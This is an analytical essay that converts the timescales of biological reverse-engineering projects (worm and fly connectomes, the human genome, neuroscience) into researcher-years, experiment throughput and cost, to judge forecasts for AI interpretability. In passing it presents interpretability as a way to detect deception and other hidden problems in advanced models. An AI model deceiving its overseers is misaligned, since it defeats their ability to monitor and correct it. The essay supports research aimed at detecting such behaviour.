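# Converting the timescales of biological reverse engineering into effort, experiments and cost, for comparison with AI interpretability

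## Why do people measure interpretability against decades of biology?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes internally, and how. A programmer chooses every instruction in ordinary software, but the developers of a neural network choose only a general layout and a training procedure. The procedure then gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well on its training examples. Interpretability is needed because nobody can tell from reading those numbers why the network gives one answer and not another.

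Biologists face a similar problem with brains and genomes, and they have worked on it for much longer. So people who ask how long it will take to understand the inside of an AI system often look to biology, where the big projects ran for decades. How good a guide those decades are depends on how many people worked on the projects, how many experiments they ran, what the experiments cost, and what the researchers counted as finishing.

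### What there is to understand

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Each weight sets how strongly one unit (a neuron) influences another, and the weights normally don't change after training. *Activations* are the values that neurons take on while the network processes a particular input, so they differ for every sentence or picture. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can recognise. A *circuit* is a set of connected features that carries out some step of the computation.

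*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what happens when a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can also make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes. Anthropic's staff once turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of their model Claude, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

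Reverse engineering a network means working backwards from its weights and activations to describe the steps it carries out in terms a person can follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls this study of internal mechanisms "mechanistic interpretability" and treats it as one approach within interpretability.

Nobody knows how much work it will take to interpret a model fully. By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, mixed together across its neurons. Nick Cammarata disputes that they are mixed together in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and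 negative responses, counted separately) have one main function. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure. The two figures come from different measures and models, so they don't show a fiftyfold advance in three years, but they suggest that estimates of the remaining work can change much faster than a forecast in decades implies.

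### The argument from biology

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Brains, genomes and trained neural networks are all complex systems that nobody designed part by part. Evolution produced the biological ones, and a training procedure produces the networks.
2. Biologists have needed decades to work out how their systems function, and much remains unexplained.
3. Interpretability will therefore need decades too.
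4. Developers may build very powerful AI sooner than that, in which case the understanding arrives too late.

Few writers commit to every step. The commentary *Neuroscience walked the interpretability path sixty years early* mostly concerns the second. It argues that interpretability researchers are now meeting problems that neuroscientists met in the 1960s and have only partly solved. Recording from single cells gave fine detail but missed what the network as a whole was doing. Brain scans showed activity across the network but missed the fine detail. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on and off, let researchers intervene, but only in specially engineered systems.

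Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a guarded version of the argument in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their book about AI risk. They observe that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot read out every neuron. They guess that interpretability is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be, and they find it hard to see the field catching up "at the current pace". They also concede that biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and have had far more money. If age and funding explain most of the gap, then the gap is weak evidence of how hard networks are to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares think some difficulty is left over, but they do not estimate how much.

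Other writers cite some of the evidence without making the forecast. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that neuroscientists' recording methods improved greatly over the past decade while a mechanistic theory of intelligent behaviour "remains elusive". Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, notes that biologists had fully mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by the 1980s, yet people still argue about how the worm works. He concludes that incomplete understanding is ordinary in a young field and doesn't make the worm a black box.

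In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) advise planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not work out, but they don't base their case on the number of years biologists needed. Part of their case concerns complexity. They argue that a modern model's weights fill terabytes while a human can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, so any explanation short enough to grasp will drop the edge cases where the risks often lie. The rest concerns interpretability's own record, which they describe as more than a decade of effort with "roughly nonexistent" returns. They mention biology, along with psychology and weather forecasting, and use biology as an example of method. Biologists begin with the higher-level characteristics of an organism, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to begin there too.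 They consider working neuron by neuron the wrong approach regardless of how long it would take.

A month earlier, in April 2025, Amodei had predicted faster progress. He wrote that he "would bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would within 5 to 10 years become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI". That puts the date between 2030 and 2035, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei still shared the worry that time could run out, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He judged the 5 to 10 years from the field's momentum after some good results and didn't derive it, just as the argument from biology doesn't derive its "decades".

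Optimists use biology as well. Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, welcomed a comparison with the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, on a podcast by the investor Sequoia Capital (*Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*). He then predicted that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) takes a lesson about method from the history of neuroscience, but no timescale. It says neuroscientists made progress by splitting a broad question, such as how the brain recognises objects, into narrower ones about what neurons represent and how other neurons read it out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reaches the pessimists' conclusion without using biology. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, because the barriers are too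 great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI.

### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the people who started mechanistic interpretability, had already written down the main reply in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He grants that neuroscientists have only begun to understand the human brain after decades of work. What he denies is that interpretability researchers work under the same conditions. His list of their advantages runs as follows:

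- They can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. There is no laboratory work and no recording noise, and if the first recording misses something they can go back to the same neurons, which haven't changed.
- They have the full wiring and also the weights. Neuroscientists who obtain a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, still don't know how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits.
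- Many networks reuse the same weights in many places, which cuts the number of distinct neurons. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in V1, an early visual area of the human brain, with about 1,000 in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1.
- They can build an input from random noise that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Whatever appears in the resulting picture is there because it made the neuron respond, which helps to separate cause from correlation.
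- They can silence a neuron, force it to a chosen value, or edit single connections.
- Everyone can study the identical network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and colleagues elsewhere never had any.

He adds that the work harms no animals and needs no ethics board.

Most of this still holds for the language models of 2026, but the comparison of neuron counts does not carry over well. A small team can look at 1,000 neurons one by one, but not at 30 million features. Access to the weights also helps less than it seems to, since Olah himself calls reading algorithms off them "tricky".

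He repeated the core of the argument in 2026, in a keynote to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in Lisbon. He told them that language models are easier to study than brains and that they had "two to three years" to influence how AI turns out. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of the talk, agreed that models are easier to study and added that one can run orders of magnitude more tests on a model than the keenest graduate student could run on a mouse. The audience was less receptive and applauded an openly hostile question. The attendee objected that many people in the room study brains because they want to understand brains.

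Olah's list gives no timeline. It gives good reasons to think that experiments on networks are faster and cheaper than experiments on animals, but it leaves open whether understanding speeds up in proportion. Critics who think cheap experiments leave the main obstacle in place would deny that it does. Olah also doesn't claim that the field is far along. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) he likens interpretability researchers to early anatomists performing the first dissections. He meant the comparison to describe the work, in which people catalogue structures before they know the principles that organise them, and not to predict how long it will take.

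### What a count of years leaves out

Calendar time is the number of years between a chosen start and a chosen end, regardless of how much work people did in between. The decade that Hendrycks and Hiscott hold against interpretability is calendar time, so it doesn't reflect how many people were working on the problem. Wiblin describes a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Ho, in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on it full time. The two descriptions don't quite agree, perhaps because one counts part-timers, but by either one, very few people worked on interpretability in the early years of that decade.

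Three other units carry more information:

- A *researcher-year* is one person working full time on a problem for one year, about 2,000 hours.
- *Experiments per year*, or *throughput*, is the number of measurements or interventions that researchers can make in a year.
- *Cost per intervention* is what it takes, in money and staff time, to change one part of the system and measure the result.

Converting hours into researcher-years can make a task look smaller. In a 2020 passage quoted in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, Olah and his colleagues asked what would happen if people were willing to spend "thousands of hours" tracing every neuron in a network and its connections. Five thousand hours, for example, is two and a half researcher-years, or six months of work for a team of five.

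We can compare two hypothetical projects that both "took ten years" by assuming a researcher-year costs $200,000, all expenses included, and dividing each project's total budget by the number of interventions it made.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 years | 10 years |
| People working full time | 5 | 500 |
| Researcher-years | 50 | 5,000 |
| Interventions per year | 100 | 100,000 |
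| Total cost | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Cost per intervention | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Projects A and B each took a decade, but they differ a hundredfold in effort and a thousandfold in throughput. The difference matters when someone uses them to forecast. A field of 250 full-time researchers would put in Project A's 50 researcher-years in about ten weeks, but would need twenty years to put in Project B's 5,000. Both estimates assume that people can divide the work freely among themselves, and often they can't, because some steps have to wait for others.

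### What counts as finished

Better units don't help compare two projects that had different goals. The cases people cite fall into four groups by *endpoint*, the result that counts as finishing a project.

- **A parts list.** The human genome sequence is one. For a neural network the nearest equivalent is a catalogue of its features.
- **A wiring map.** This is the connectome of a worm or a fly. A network's weights amount to a wiring map of its neurons, complete on the day training ends.
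- **The mechanism of one behaviour.** Researchers can explain how the system does one particular thing, as with the route from Dallas to Austin.
- **Prediction of the whole system.** Researchers can say in advance what the system will do across the situations it may meet. A faithful simulation of the worm would belong here.

Biological projects can be compared with interpretability only when both have the same endpoint. For example, the years biologists spent drawing connectomes can't be used to forecast how long interpretability will take, because interpretability researchers start with the neuron-level map. The argument from biology therefore has to be based on work to explain mechanisms or predict the behavior of the whole system.

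Timescales are comparable only if the efforts share an endpoint, but efforts that share one can still differ a lot. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a months-long effort by DeepMind researchers to find the circuit for a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which produced only a partial explanation. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI reports circuits that a person can often understand fully in a day. Both efforts sought the mechanism of one behaviour, but Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, and the day covers only the time spent understanding a circuit that their method had already isolated.

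Whole-system prediction is the least clearly defined of the four. Gao admits that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding", and one commenter on his post calls the goal unattainable because no human could hold all the detail that an AI contains. Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as their standard, since its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Ho's promise to "figure it all out" by 2028 sounds close to that standard. Amodei's MRI is a less demanding goal and doesn't fit neatly among the endpoints, because a scan might catch deception reliably while leaving most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Ho's 2028 and Amodei's 2030 to 2035 are therefore dates for different goals. Henry's worm also involves two goals, since biologists finished its wiring map in the 1980s and have spent the forty years since then searching for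 its mechanisms.

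## How many researcher-years did the biological projects take?

Biologists usually record when a project began and ended, and often what it cost, but they rarely record how many hours people spent on it. Anyone who wants a total in researcher-years has to reconstruct one.

The simplest way to estimate researcher-years is to multiply the number of people by the number of years, but this tends to overestimate because most people divide their time between several jobs. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, a 2025 paper on the nervous system of the male fruit fly, reports that 29 expert proofreaders spent three years correcting the map. Multiplying gives 87 researcher-years, but the team estimates 44.

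Logged hours give a better estimate where they exist. Researchers time a sample of tasks and multiply the average by the number of tasks. The total can be quite accurate for the tasks they timed, but it leaves out all other work, such as building the tools and failed attempts.

The last resort is to count publications and assume an amount of work for each. The group that mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* published about five papers on it between 1975 and 1986. At one researcher-year per paper, the map would have taken about five researcher-years, which is far too few for a project that occupied several people for well over a decade.

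### The worm

This history of the worm map comes mostly from *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015). Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, England, was looking for an animal small enough for its whole nervous system to fit under an electron microscope, and in 1963 he asked a colleague for a culture of *C. elegans*. Nichol Thomson, an experienced microscopist, cut the worms into very thin slices and photographed them. In 1969 Brenner hired John White, a physics graduate who knew about computers, to trace the neurons from slice to slice.

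White first tried to computerise the tracing. The laboratory bought a computer called a Modular I, but somebody had to write an operating system, a text editor and a filing system for it first. White got the tracing program to run and described it in his PhD thesis, but it never worked well enough because the computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. So Eileen Southgate, a technician, joined White in tracing the neurons by hand, with coloured pens on large photographic prints. Donna Albertson, a visiting scientist, traced the separate nervous system of the worm's throat.

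Emmons counts 15 years from White's arrival to completion. The Royal Society received the manuscript of *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) in August 1984. It was not published until 1986, partly because it was 350 pages over the journal's limit and money had to be found to print it.

Other accounts give durations of about ten years for the same map. That is roughly the time from the mid-1970s, when the first partial maps appeared, to the submission of the manuscript. Counting from Brenner's 1963 letter to publication gives 23 years.

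A low estimate is 20 researcher-years, which assumes that White and Southgate worked full time for ten years. A high estimate is 60, which assumes that the paper's four authors worked full time for 15 years. The second estimate is probably too high, even though it omits Albertson, because Brenner handed the microscopy over to White and turned to worm genetics, and White also spent time on other experiments, including killing single cells with a laser.

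A cost estimate gives a partial check. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for 302 neurons. That would pay for 25 researcher-years at the $200,000 per researcher-year assumed earlier for the two hypothetical projects. The two methods aren't fully independent if the cost estimate started from a guess about labour, but a range of 20 to 60 researcher-years seems reasonable.

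### The fly

FlyWire is a consortium led from Princeton University that published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then corrected its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The press releases say that proofreading took 33 person-years. The figure comes from the methods section of the main paper, by Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, and they worked it out as follows:

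1. Contributors made 3,013,513 edits. In each one, a person either joined two pieces of a neuron that the software had separated or split two neurons that it had run together.
2. The team had timings for 29,135 early proofreading tasks, after it discarded tasks with more than 500 edits.
3. People took much longer per edit on tasks that needed only a few edits, and the second round of proofreading consisted mostly of such tasks. The team therefore calculated a separate average for each round and took the mean of the two, which was 79 seconds per edit.
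4. Multiplying 3,013,513 edits by 79 seconds gives about 66,100 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 33.1 person-years.

Dorkenwald and colleagues call this a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on the average of 79 seconds. An average of 60 seconds would give 25 person-years, and 100 seconds would give 42.

A second published figure gives a total a third lower than the one based on edits. The Transmitter's *Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed, with help from citizen scientists* reported in 2023 that each neuron needed about 19 minutes of proofreading, citing a 2021 paper about the FlyWire platform. At that rate, 139,255 neurons would take about 44,000 hours, or 22 researcher-years. The total based on edits implies about 28 minutes per neuron.

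The most likely explanation is that the 19 minutes came from early work on the platform, while the three million edits include everything done later. After correcting the obvious neurons, the proofreaders worked through the remaining fragments in order of size, and a group of experts then reviewed several thousand segments again. An even earlier figure is probably consistent with both. Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues (2020) wrote in *FlyWire* that people could reconstruct most neurons within 1.5 hours. If every neuron had taken 1.5 hours, the brain would have needed 104 researcher-years, but 1.5 hours was an upper limit for most neurons and is a poor guide to the average.

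So 20 to 40 researcher-years is a fair range for the proofreading. Multiplying people by years would greatly overestimate the effort. Princeton University's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain* mentions more than 280 community members and about two years spent correcting errors, which would make 560 researcher-years. Most members worked far less than two full years. More than 200 people made over 100 edits each, but 100 edits take only a little over two hours at the average speed.

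Both the 22 and the 33 leave out most of the other work:

- Davi Bock's team, then at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, sliced the brain into more than 7,000 sections and took about 21 million images of them. The team released the images in 2018, before FlyWire existed.
- Programmers built the software that aligned the images, traced the neurons and let hundreds of people edit one map at the same time. The tracing models had learned from EyeWire, an online game whose players had spent years piecing together neurons from a mouse's retina.
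- Other research groups supplied the software that found the synapses (the contact points between neurons) and predicted which chemical each neuron releases.
- Once most of the proofreading was over, a Cambridge group turned to labelling the neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* counts more than 800,000 labels. Princeton University describes the 33 person-years as covering both proofreading and annotation, but the calculation in the paper includes only edits.

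Estimates of how much work the map would have taken without AI disagree much more. Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, told Princeton University that it would have taken almost 50,000 person-years. *Scientists just used A.I. to map a fruit fly's brain* (Shin, 2023) reports an estimate of roughly 2,000 from Gregory Jefferis, who worked on the project in Cambridge. Seung's figure is about 25 times Jefferis's, and neither published a calculation.

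Jefferis and Seung may have had different tasks in mind. Jefferis described people clicking along the path of each neuron, which produces a line drawing. In The Public's Radio's *From fruit fly to this guy*, Seung compared the job to filling in an enormous three-dimensional colouring book, with the whole volume of every cell to be coloured. Spread over 139,255 neurons, Jefferis's figure comes to about 29 hours per neuron and Seung's to about 720. The worm map took between 130 and 400 hours per neuron on the estimate above, which also includes imaging and the failed computer system. The worm map was a line drawing too, so Jefferis's figure is the better one to compare with it. His figure implies that AI cut the tracing labour by a factor of about 60, while Seung's implies a factor of about 1,500.

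The labour depends heavily on the tools. Proofreaders at Janelia spent 50 person-years on the "hemibrain", a map of part of a fly's brain that appeared in 2020 and contains about 25,000 neurons. That is four hours per neuron, compared with 28 minutes for FlyWire. The comparison slightly overstates FlyWire's advantage, because more than half of its neurons lie in the visual areas, where they are on average a third as long as those in the central brain.

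In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on past corrections and used it to attach 200,000 stray fragments in the map of the male fly's nervous system without human help. They estimated that this would take four person-years by hand, assuming a proofreader attaches about 200 fragments a day. Researcher-years include only the work people do, so they would omit almost all of this and fall whenever a machine takes over part of the job, even if the finished map is just as large.

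### The genome

The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion and ran from 1990 to 2003. Its researcher-years have to be estimated by dividing that budget by an assumed cost per researcher-year, which covers salaries, equipment, chemicals and buildings.

| Assumed cost per researcher-year | Researcher-years | Average number of people over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 30,000 | 2,300 |
| $200,000 | 15,000 | 1,150 |
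| $300,000 | 10,000 | 770 |

The lowest cost allows for 1990s salaries, and the highest allows for the share of the money spent on sequencing machines and supplies. There is no strong reason to prefer one row over another, so the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about three.

The $3 billion also paid for work on the genomes of other species, on better sequencing technology and on the ethics of genetics. If only half the money went to the human sequence, the range falls to between 5,000 and 15,000 researcher-years. But the budget excludes what the company Celera spent sequencing a human genome in competition with the public project, and the cost of the 1970s research that produced the sequencing method both used.

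Put side by side, the three projects look like this:

| Project | Calendar time | Researcher-years | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm connectome | 15 years (1969–1984) | 20–60 | Nearly all the work, including the failed computer system |
| Fly connectome | About 5 years (2019–2024) | 20–40 | Proofreading only |
| Human genome | 13 years (1990–2003) | 10,000–30,000 | Everything the public budget paid for |

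The worm and genome projects took almost the same number of years, but the genome project took at least 160 times as much labour, and perhaps 1,500 times. This gap is wider than the hundredfold difference between the hypothetical Projects A and B.

### Interpretability

There are no timesheets for interpretability either, so the estimate starts with headcount. In 2025, organisations whose main subject was interpretability had about 122 full-time staff. Anthropic had 40 of them, Goodfire 29, the non-profit laboratory Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12. Six smaller groups had the rest.

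This is almost certainly an undercount. It assigns each organisation to a single subject, so it leaves out Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind and Leo Gao's work at OpenAI, because both companies do many other kinds of safety research. It also misses most academics, especially those who work on interpretability without calling it AI safety. Some staff at interpretability organisations do other things, which causes a smaller overcount.

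Two other estimates from 2025 are somewhat higher. Eric Ho's guess, mentioned in the last section, was fewer than 150 people working full time. Nanda told Wiblin in July that the field had "fairly recently" grown to "a couple of hundred people", though he may have included people who spend only part of their time on it. A range of 122 to 250 covers all three estimates.

The best available figure for 2026 is an extrapolation, which puts the number of people working on interpretability between 148 and 303. It assumes that this number grew at the same rate as the number of people in technical AI safety as a whole, which rose by about 21 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025. The true number may well be higher, because interpretability has recently grown faster than the rest of the field.

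A cumulative total also requires headcounts for the earlier years. Wiblin's "handful of researchers" in 2020 could mean 5 people, or perhaps 20 if it includes part-timers and academics. The estimate below assumes that this number grew by a steady percentage each year until 2025. It starts in 2015, to match the decade of effort that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite in criticizing the field, and assumes 2 people a year before 2020 in the low case and 10 in the high case.

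| Year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, all five years | 10 | 50 |
| 2020 | 5 | 20 |
| 2021 | 9 | 33 |
| 2022 | 18 | 55 |
| 2023 | 34 | 91 |
| 2024 | 64 | 151 |
| 2025 | 122 | 250 |
| 2026 | 148 | 303 |
| Total researcher-years | 410 | 953 |

People have put about 400 to 1,000 researcher-years into interpretability. The early rows are guesses, but even if the true figure for 2015 to 2019 were three times the high guess, the upper total would rise by only about a tenth. Whether we use 122 or 250 people for 2025 affects the total much more.

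Around 60 per cent of the total falls in 2025 and 2026. When Hendrycks and Hiscott published their criticism in May 2025, the field had done perhaps 200 to 500 researcher-years of work, most of it since the start of 2023. Their complaint about poor returns could still be right, since even 200 researcher-years is several times the labour that went into the worm map.

These totals count only people who try to explain what happens inside a network. They would be considerably higher if they included everyone doing academic research on "explainable AI", much of which is about which parts of an input influenced an output.

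### Brain emulation and neuroscience

Brain emulation is probably the biological project closest to interpretability in ambition. Its researchers want to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this. By the headcounts above, interpretability in 2025 had at least a quarter as many people, and possibly half as many or more.

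Neuroscience as a whole is far larger. The Society for Neuroscience, its main professional body, has more than 30,000 members, and many neuroscientists don't belong to it. Even if each member counted as half a full-time researcher, neuroscience would produce 15,000 researcher-years a year. On that assumption, neuroscientists do as much work in one and a half to three and a half weeks as interpretability researchers have done in their field's whole history.

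Most of that labour has little to do with reverse engineering a brain, since many neuroscientists study diseases, drugs or how the nervous system develops. Still, the claim that "neuroscience has had decades and still doesn't understand the brain" refers to hundreds of thousands of researcher-years. It is weak evidence about what a field will achieve after a few hundred researcher-years, because nobody has run interpretability at anything like the scale of neuroscience. A pessimist could argue, though, that if hundreds of thousands of researcher-years were not enough for brains, and networks are anywhere near as hard, then a field of a few hundred people will need a very large advantage from its better experimental access.

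### Where a project begins and ends

A project's total often depends more on which work is included than on any error in the counting. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, estimate that under 500 people work directly on brain emulation, but that the figure could be as high as 5,000 if it includes the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

The total for the fly map, a finished project, also depends on what is counted. The narrowest total is the 33 person-years of proofreading. But the Cambridge group started its labelling from cell types that the hemibrain team had proposed, so there is a case for adding the hemibrain's 50 person-years. There is also a case for adding the work of developing the method. Dorkenwald and colleagues credit a small community that began working on the technology in the 2000s, and a person quoted in Science News' *Scientists have traced all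 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* looks back over "almost 20 years". Nobody has counted the people in that community. If it averaged 25 full-time people over 20 years, an assumption made only for illustration, it put in another 500 researcher-years.

| What the total includes | Researcher-years |
|---|---|
| Corrections to the FlyWire map | 33 |
| The above, plus the hemibrain's proofreading | 83 |
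| The above, plus 20 years of method development by 25 people (assumed) | 583 |

The narrow total is a good guide to the work of mapping a second fly, because researchers can now buy or download the methods. The male fly's map took a similar amount of work, 44 person-years, and also covers the nerve cord. The wide total is the one to use when asking how long it took people to become able to map a fly.

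Interpretability researchers are mostly in the second position, because they are still working out which methods give correct explanations, so the wide total is the fairer comparison for the field as a whole. The narrow total suits a single study that uses existing tools.

The wide boundary has its own problem, because it is unclear where to stop counting. The fly project relied on electron microscopes, a century of fly genetics and advances in machine learning unrelated to flies. Interpretability relies on trained models, chips and software that AI companies developed for other purposes, and the 400 to 1,000 researcher-years include none of that labour. A usable rule is to count work that people did mainly for the goal and leave out what they would have done anyway. Under that rule, the total for the worm map includes Thomson's slices and White's failed computer system but not the invention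 of the electron microscope.

Comparisons mislead when the two sides are drawn with different boundaries. The whole field of interpretability has used between 7 and 48 times the labour of the worm project, which suggests it should have more to show for it. It has also used far less than one per cent of the labour of neuroscience as a whole, which suggests it has barely begun. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so writers can reach either conclusion by choosing which biological total to quote. Comparing field with field, or project with project, prevents this, but the fly's 583 and interpretability's 400 to 1,000 are still totals for different endpoints.

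## How many experiments can be run in a year, and what does each one cost?

The amount of evidence a researcher can gather in a year varies greatly between fields. Before neuroscientists can switch on a single neuron in a worm, they have to breed a suitable animal and hold it still under a microscope. An interpretability researcher can change a value inside a network and see the result in a fraction of a second. This speed is an advantage, but simply counting experiments overstates it.

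### What counts as one experiment

A recording measures a system without changing it. An intervention also changes part of the system, so it can distinguish between explanations that fit the same recording. For instance, if two neurons always fire together, one might drive the other, or a third might drive both. Silencing one of them helps distinguish these possibilities. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings alone often can't determine the settings of a brain model, and they want more data from targeted interventions.

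Raw counts can also exaggerate the evidence. In one set of recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a team measured about 150 neurons in the head of each of about 60 freely moving worms, 1.7 times a second, for about 1,000 minutes in total, which makes about 15 million measurements. But successive measurements of one neuron tend to be similar, and a test of whether a finding holds for worms in general has only about 60 independent cases, one for each animal.

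Prompts can be near-copies of each other in the same way. Statisticians have a standard correction for tests that come in similar groups:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the total number of tests, *m* is the number in each group, and *r* is how strongly results within a group resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). If a researcher writes 20 sentences and makes 50 versions of each by changing the names, the result is 1,000 prompts. If *r* is 0.5, those prompts provide only about as much information as 39 independent ones.

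An intervention is more informative when its result could surprise the people running it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment that researchers began in order to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes. They found a "rabbit" feature that was active before Claude started the line ending in that word. When they suppressed the feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit", which was good evidence that it had been planning, contrary to their guess.

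Other interventions can hardly fail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hold activations at preset values up to a chosen layer of the network, so direct effects before that layer automatically match their prediction. The researchers put more weight on changes in the model's final output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. A raw count gives each of these interventions the same weight as the rabbit experiment.

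### Recording from neurons

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording used studies going back to the 1950s to show that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years. Later estimates of progress are higher. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a fivefold rise in data acquisition per decade since the 1980s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives an increase of about 100 times over the past 25 years in the number of neurons recorded at once.

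| Estimate | Period | Reported growth | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording | 1950s to about 2010 | Doubling every 7 years | 2.7-fold |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* | Since the 1980s | Fivefold per decade | 5-fold |
| Allen Institute | Past 25 years | 100-fold | 6-fold |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 2008 to 2025 | 100-fold | 15-fold |

The estimates measure different things. Stevenson and Kording counted neurons, mostly in studies that used electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues multiplied the number of neurons by how often the equipment sampled each one, and they included optical methods, which make active neurons glow under a microscope.

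Maximilian Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that researchers in the 1980s could sample perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 values a second. They can now sample a million cells about 20 times a second, or about 20 million values a second. Schons calls this a thousandfold increase, but his figures give an increase of twenty-thousandfold.

The records also involve trade-offs. Optical recordings of a million neurons cover only one or two per cent of a mouse's brain, and they are too slow to catch every spike (the brief electrical pulse many neurons use to signal). Patch clamping, which measures a cell's voltage through a fine glass pipette, is precise to the millisecond, but in worms researchers can patch only one or a very few cells at a time, and they must first cut open and immobilise the animal. Nobody has recorded 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at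 once. The best recordings reach about 80 per cent in young zebrafish and half in the worm.

According to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, an hour of neural recording costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, most of which pays for equipment and development.

### Interventions on neurons

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi et al., 2023) describes one of the largest sets of interventions on a nervous system. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording the others with a microscope. They activated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms, which allows at most 80 interventions per worm, or about 9,000 in total.

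They used these to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. They got more pairs than interventions because each activation shows how all the other recorded neurons respond. This is about a quarter of the possible pairs among the worm's 300 neurons, counting A to B and B to A separately. The signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

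No published price exists for one of these activations, but we can estimate a rough one from the figures above. At one activation every 30 seconds, an hour of recording includes 120. If that hour costs between $2,000 and $20,000, each activation costs between about $17 and $170. A laboratory that tested two worms a day on 200 days a year, with 80 activations per worm, would make 32,000 activations a year.

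### Interventions on genes

Geneticists have gone much further in making interventions in bulk. In the 1990s, a laboratory typically needed a year or more to produce a mouse with one gene deleted. By 2002 a consortium had deleted almost all of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, one per strain. Someone still had to test each strain in its own container.

A method called Perturb-seq, which dates from 2016, lets researchers mix thousands of interventions in one dish:

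1. They make a library of guide molecules. Each guide directs the gene-editing system CRISPR to one gene.
2. They add the library to a large population of cells, in proportions that give most of the altered cells a single guide.
3. They sequence the contents of each cell separately. This reveals which guide the cell received and how active thousands of its genes are.
4. They average the cells that received the same guide and compare them with unaltered cells.

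In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle and colleagues (2022) reduced the activity of 9,866 genes in a line of human leukaemia cells. Including smaller experiments run alongside, they sequenced more than 2.5 million cells. Readings from single cells are noisy, so each gene needs many cells, and the number of interventions is therefore closer to 10,000 than to 2.5 million.

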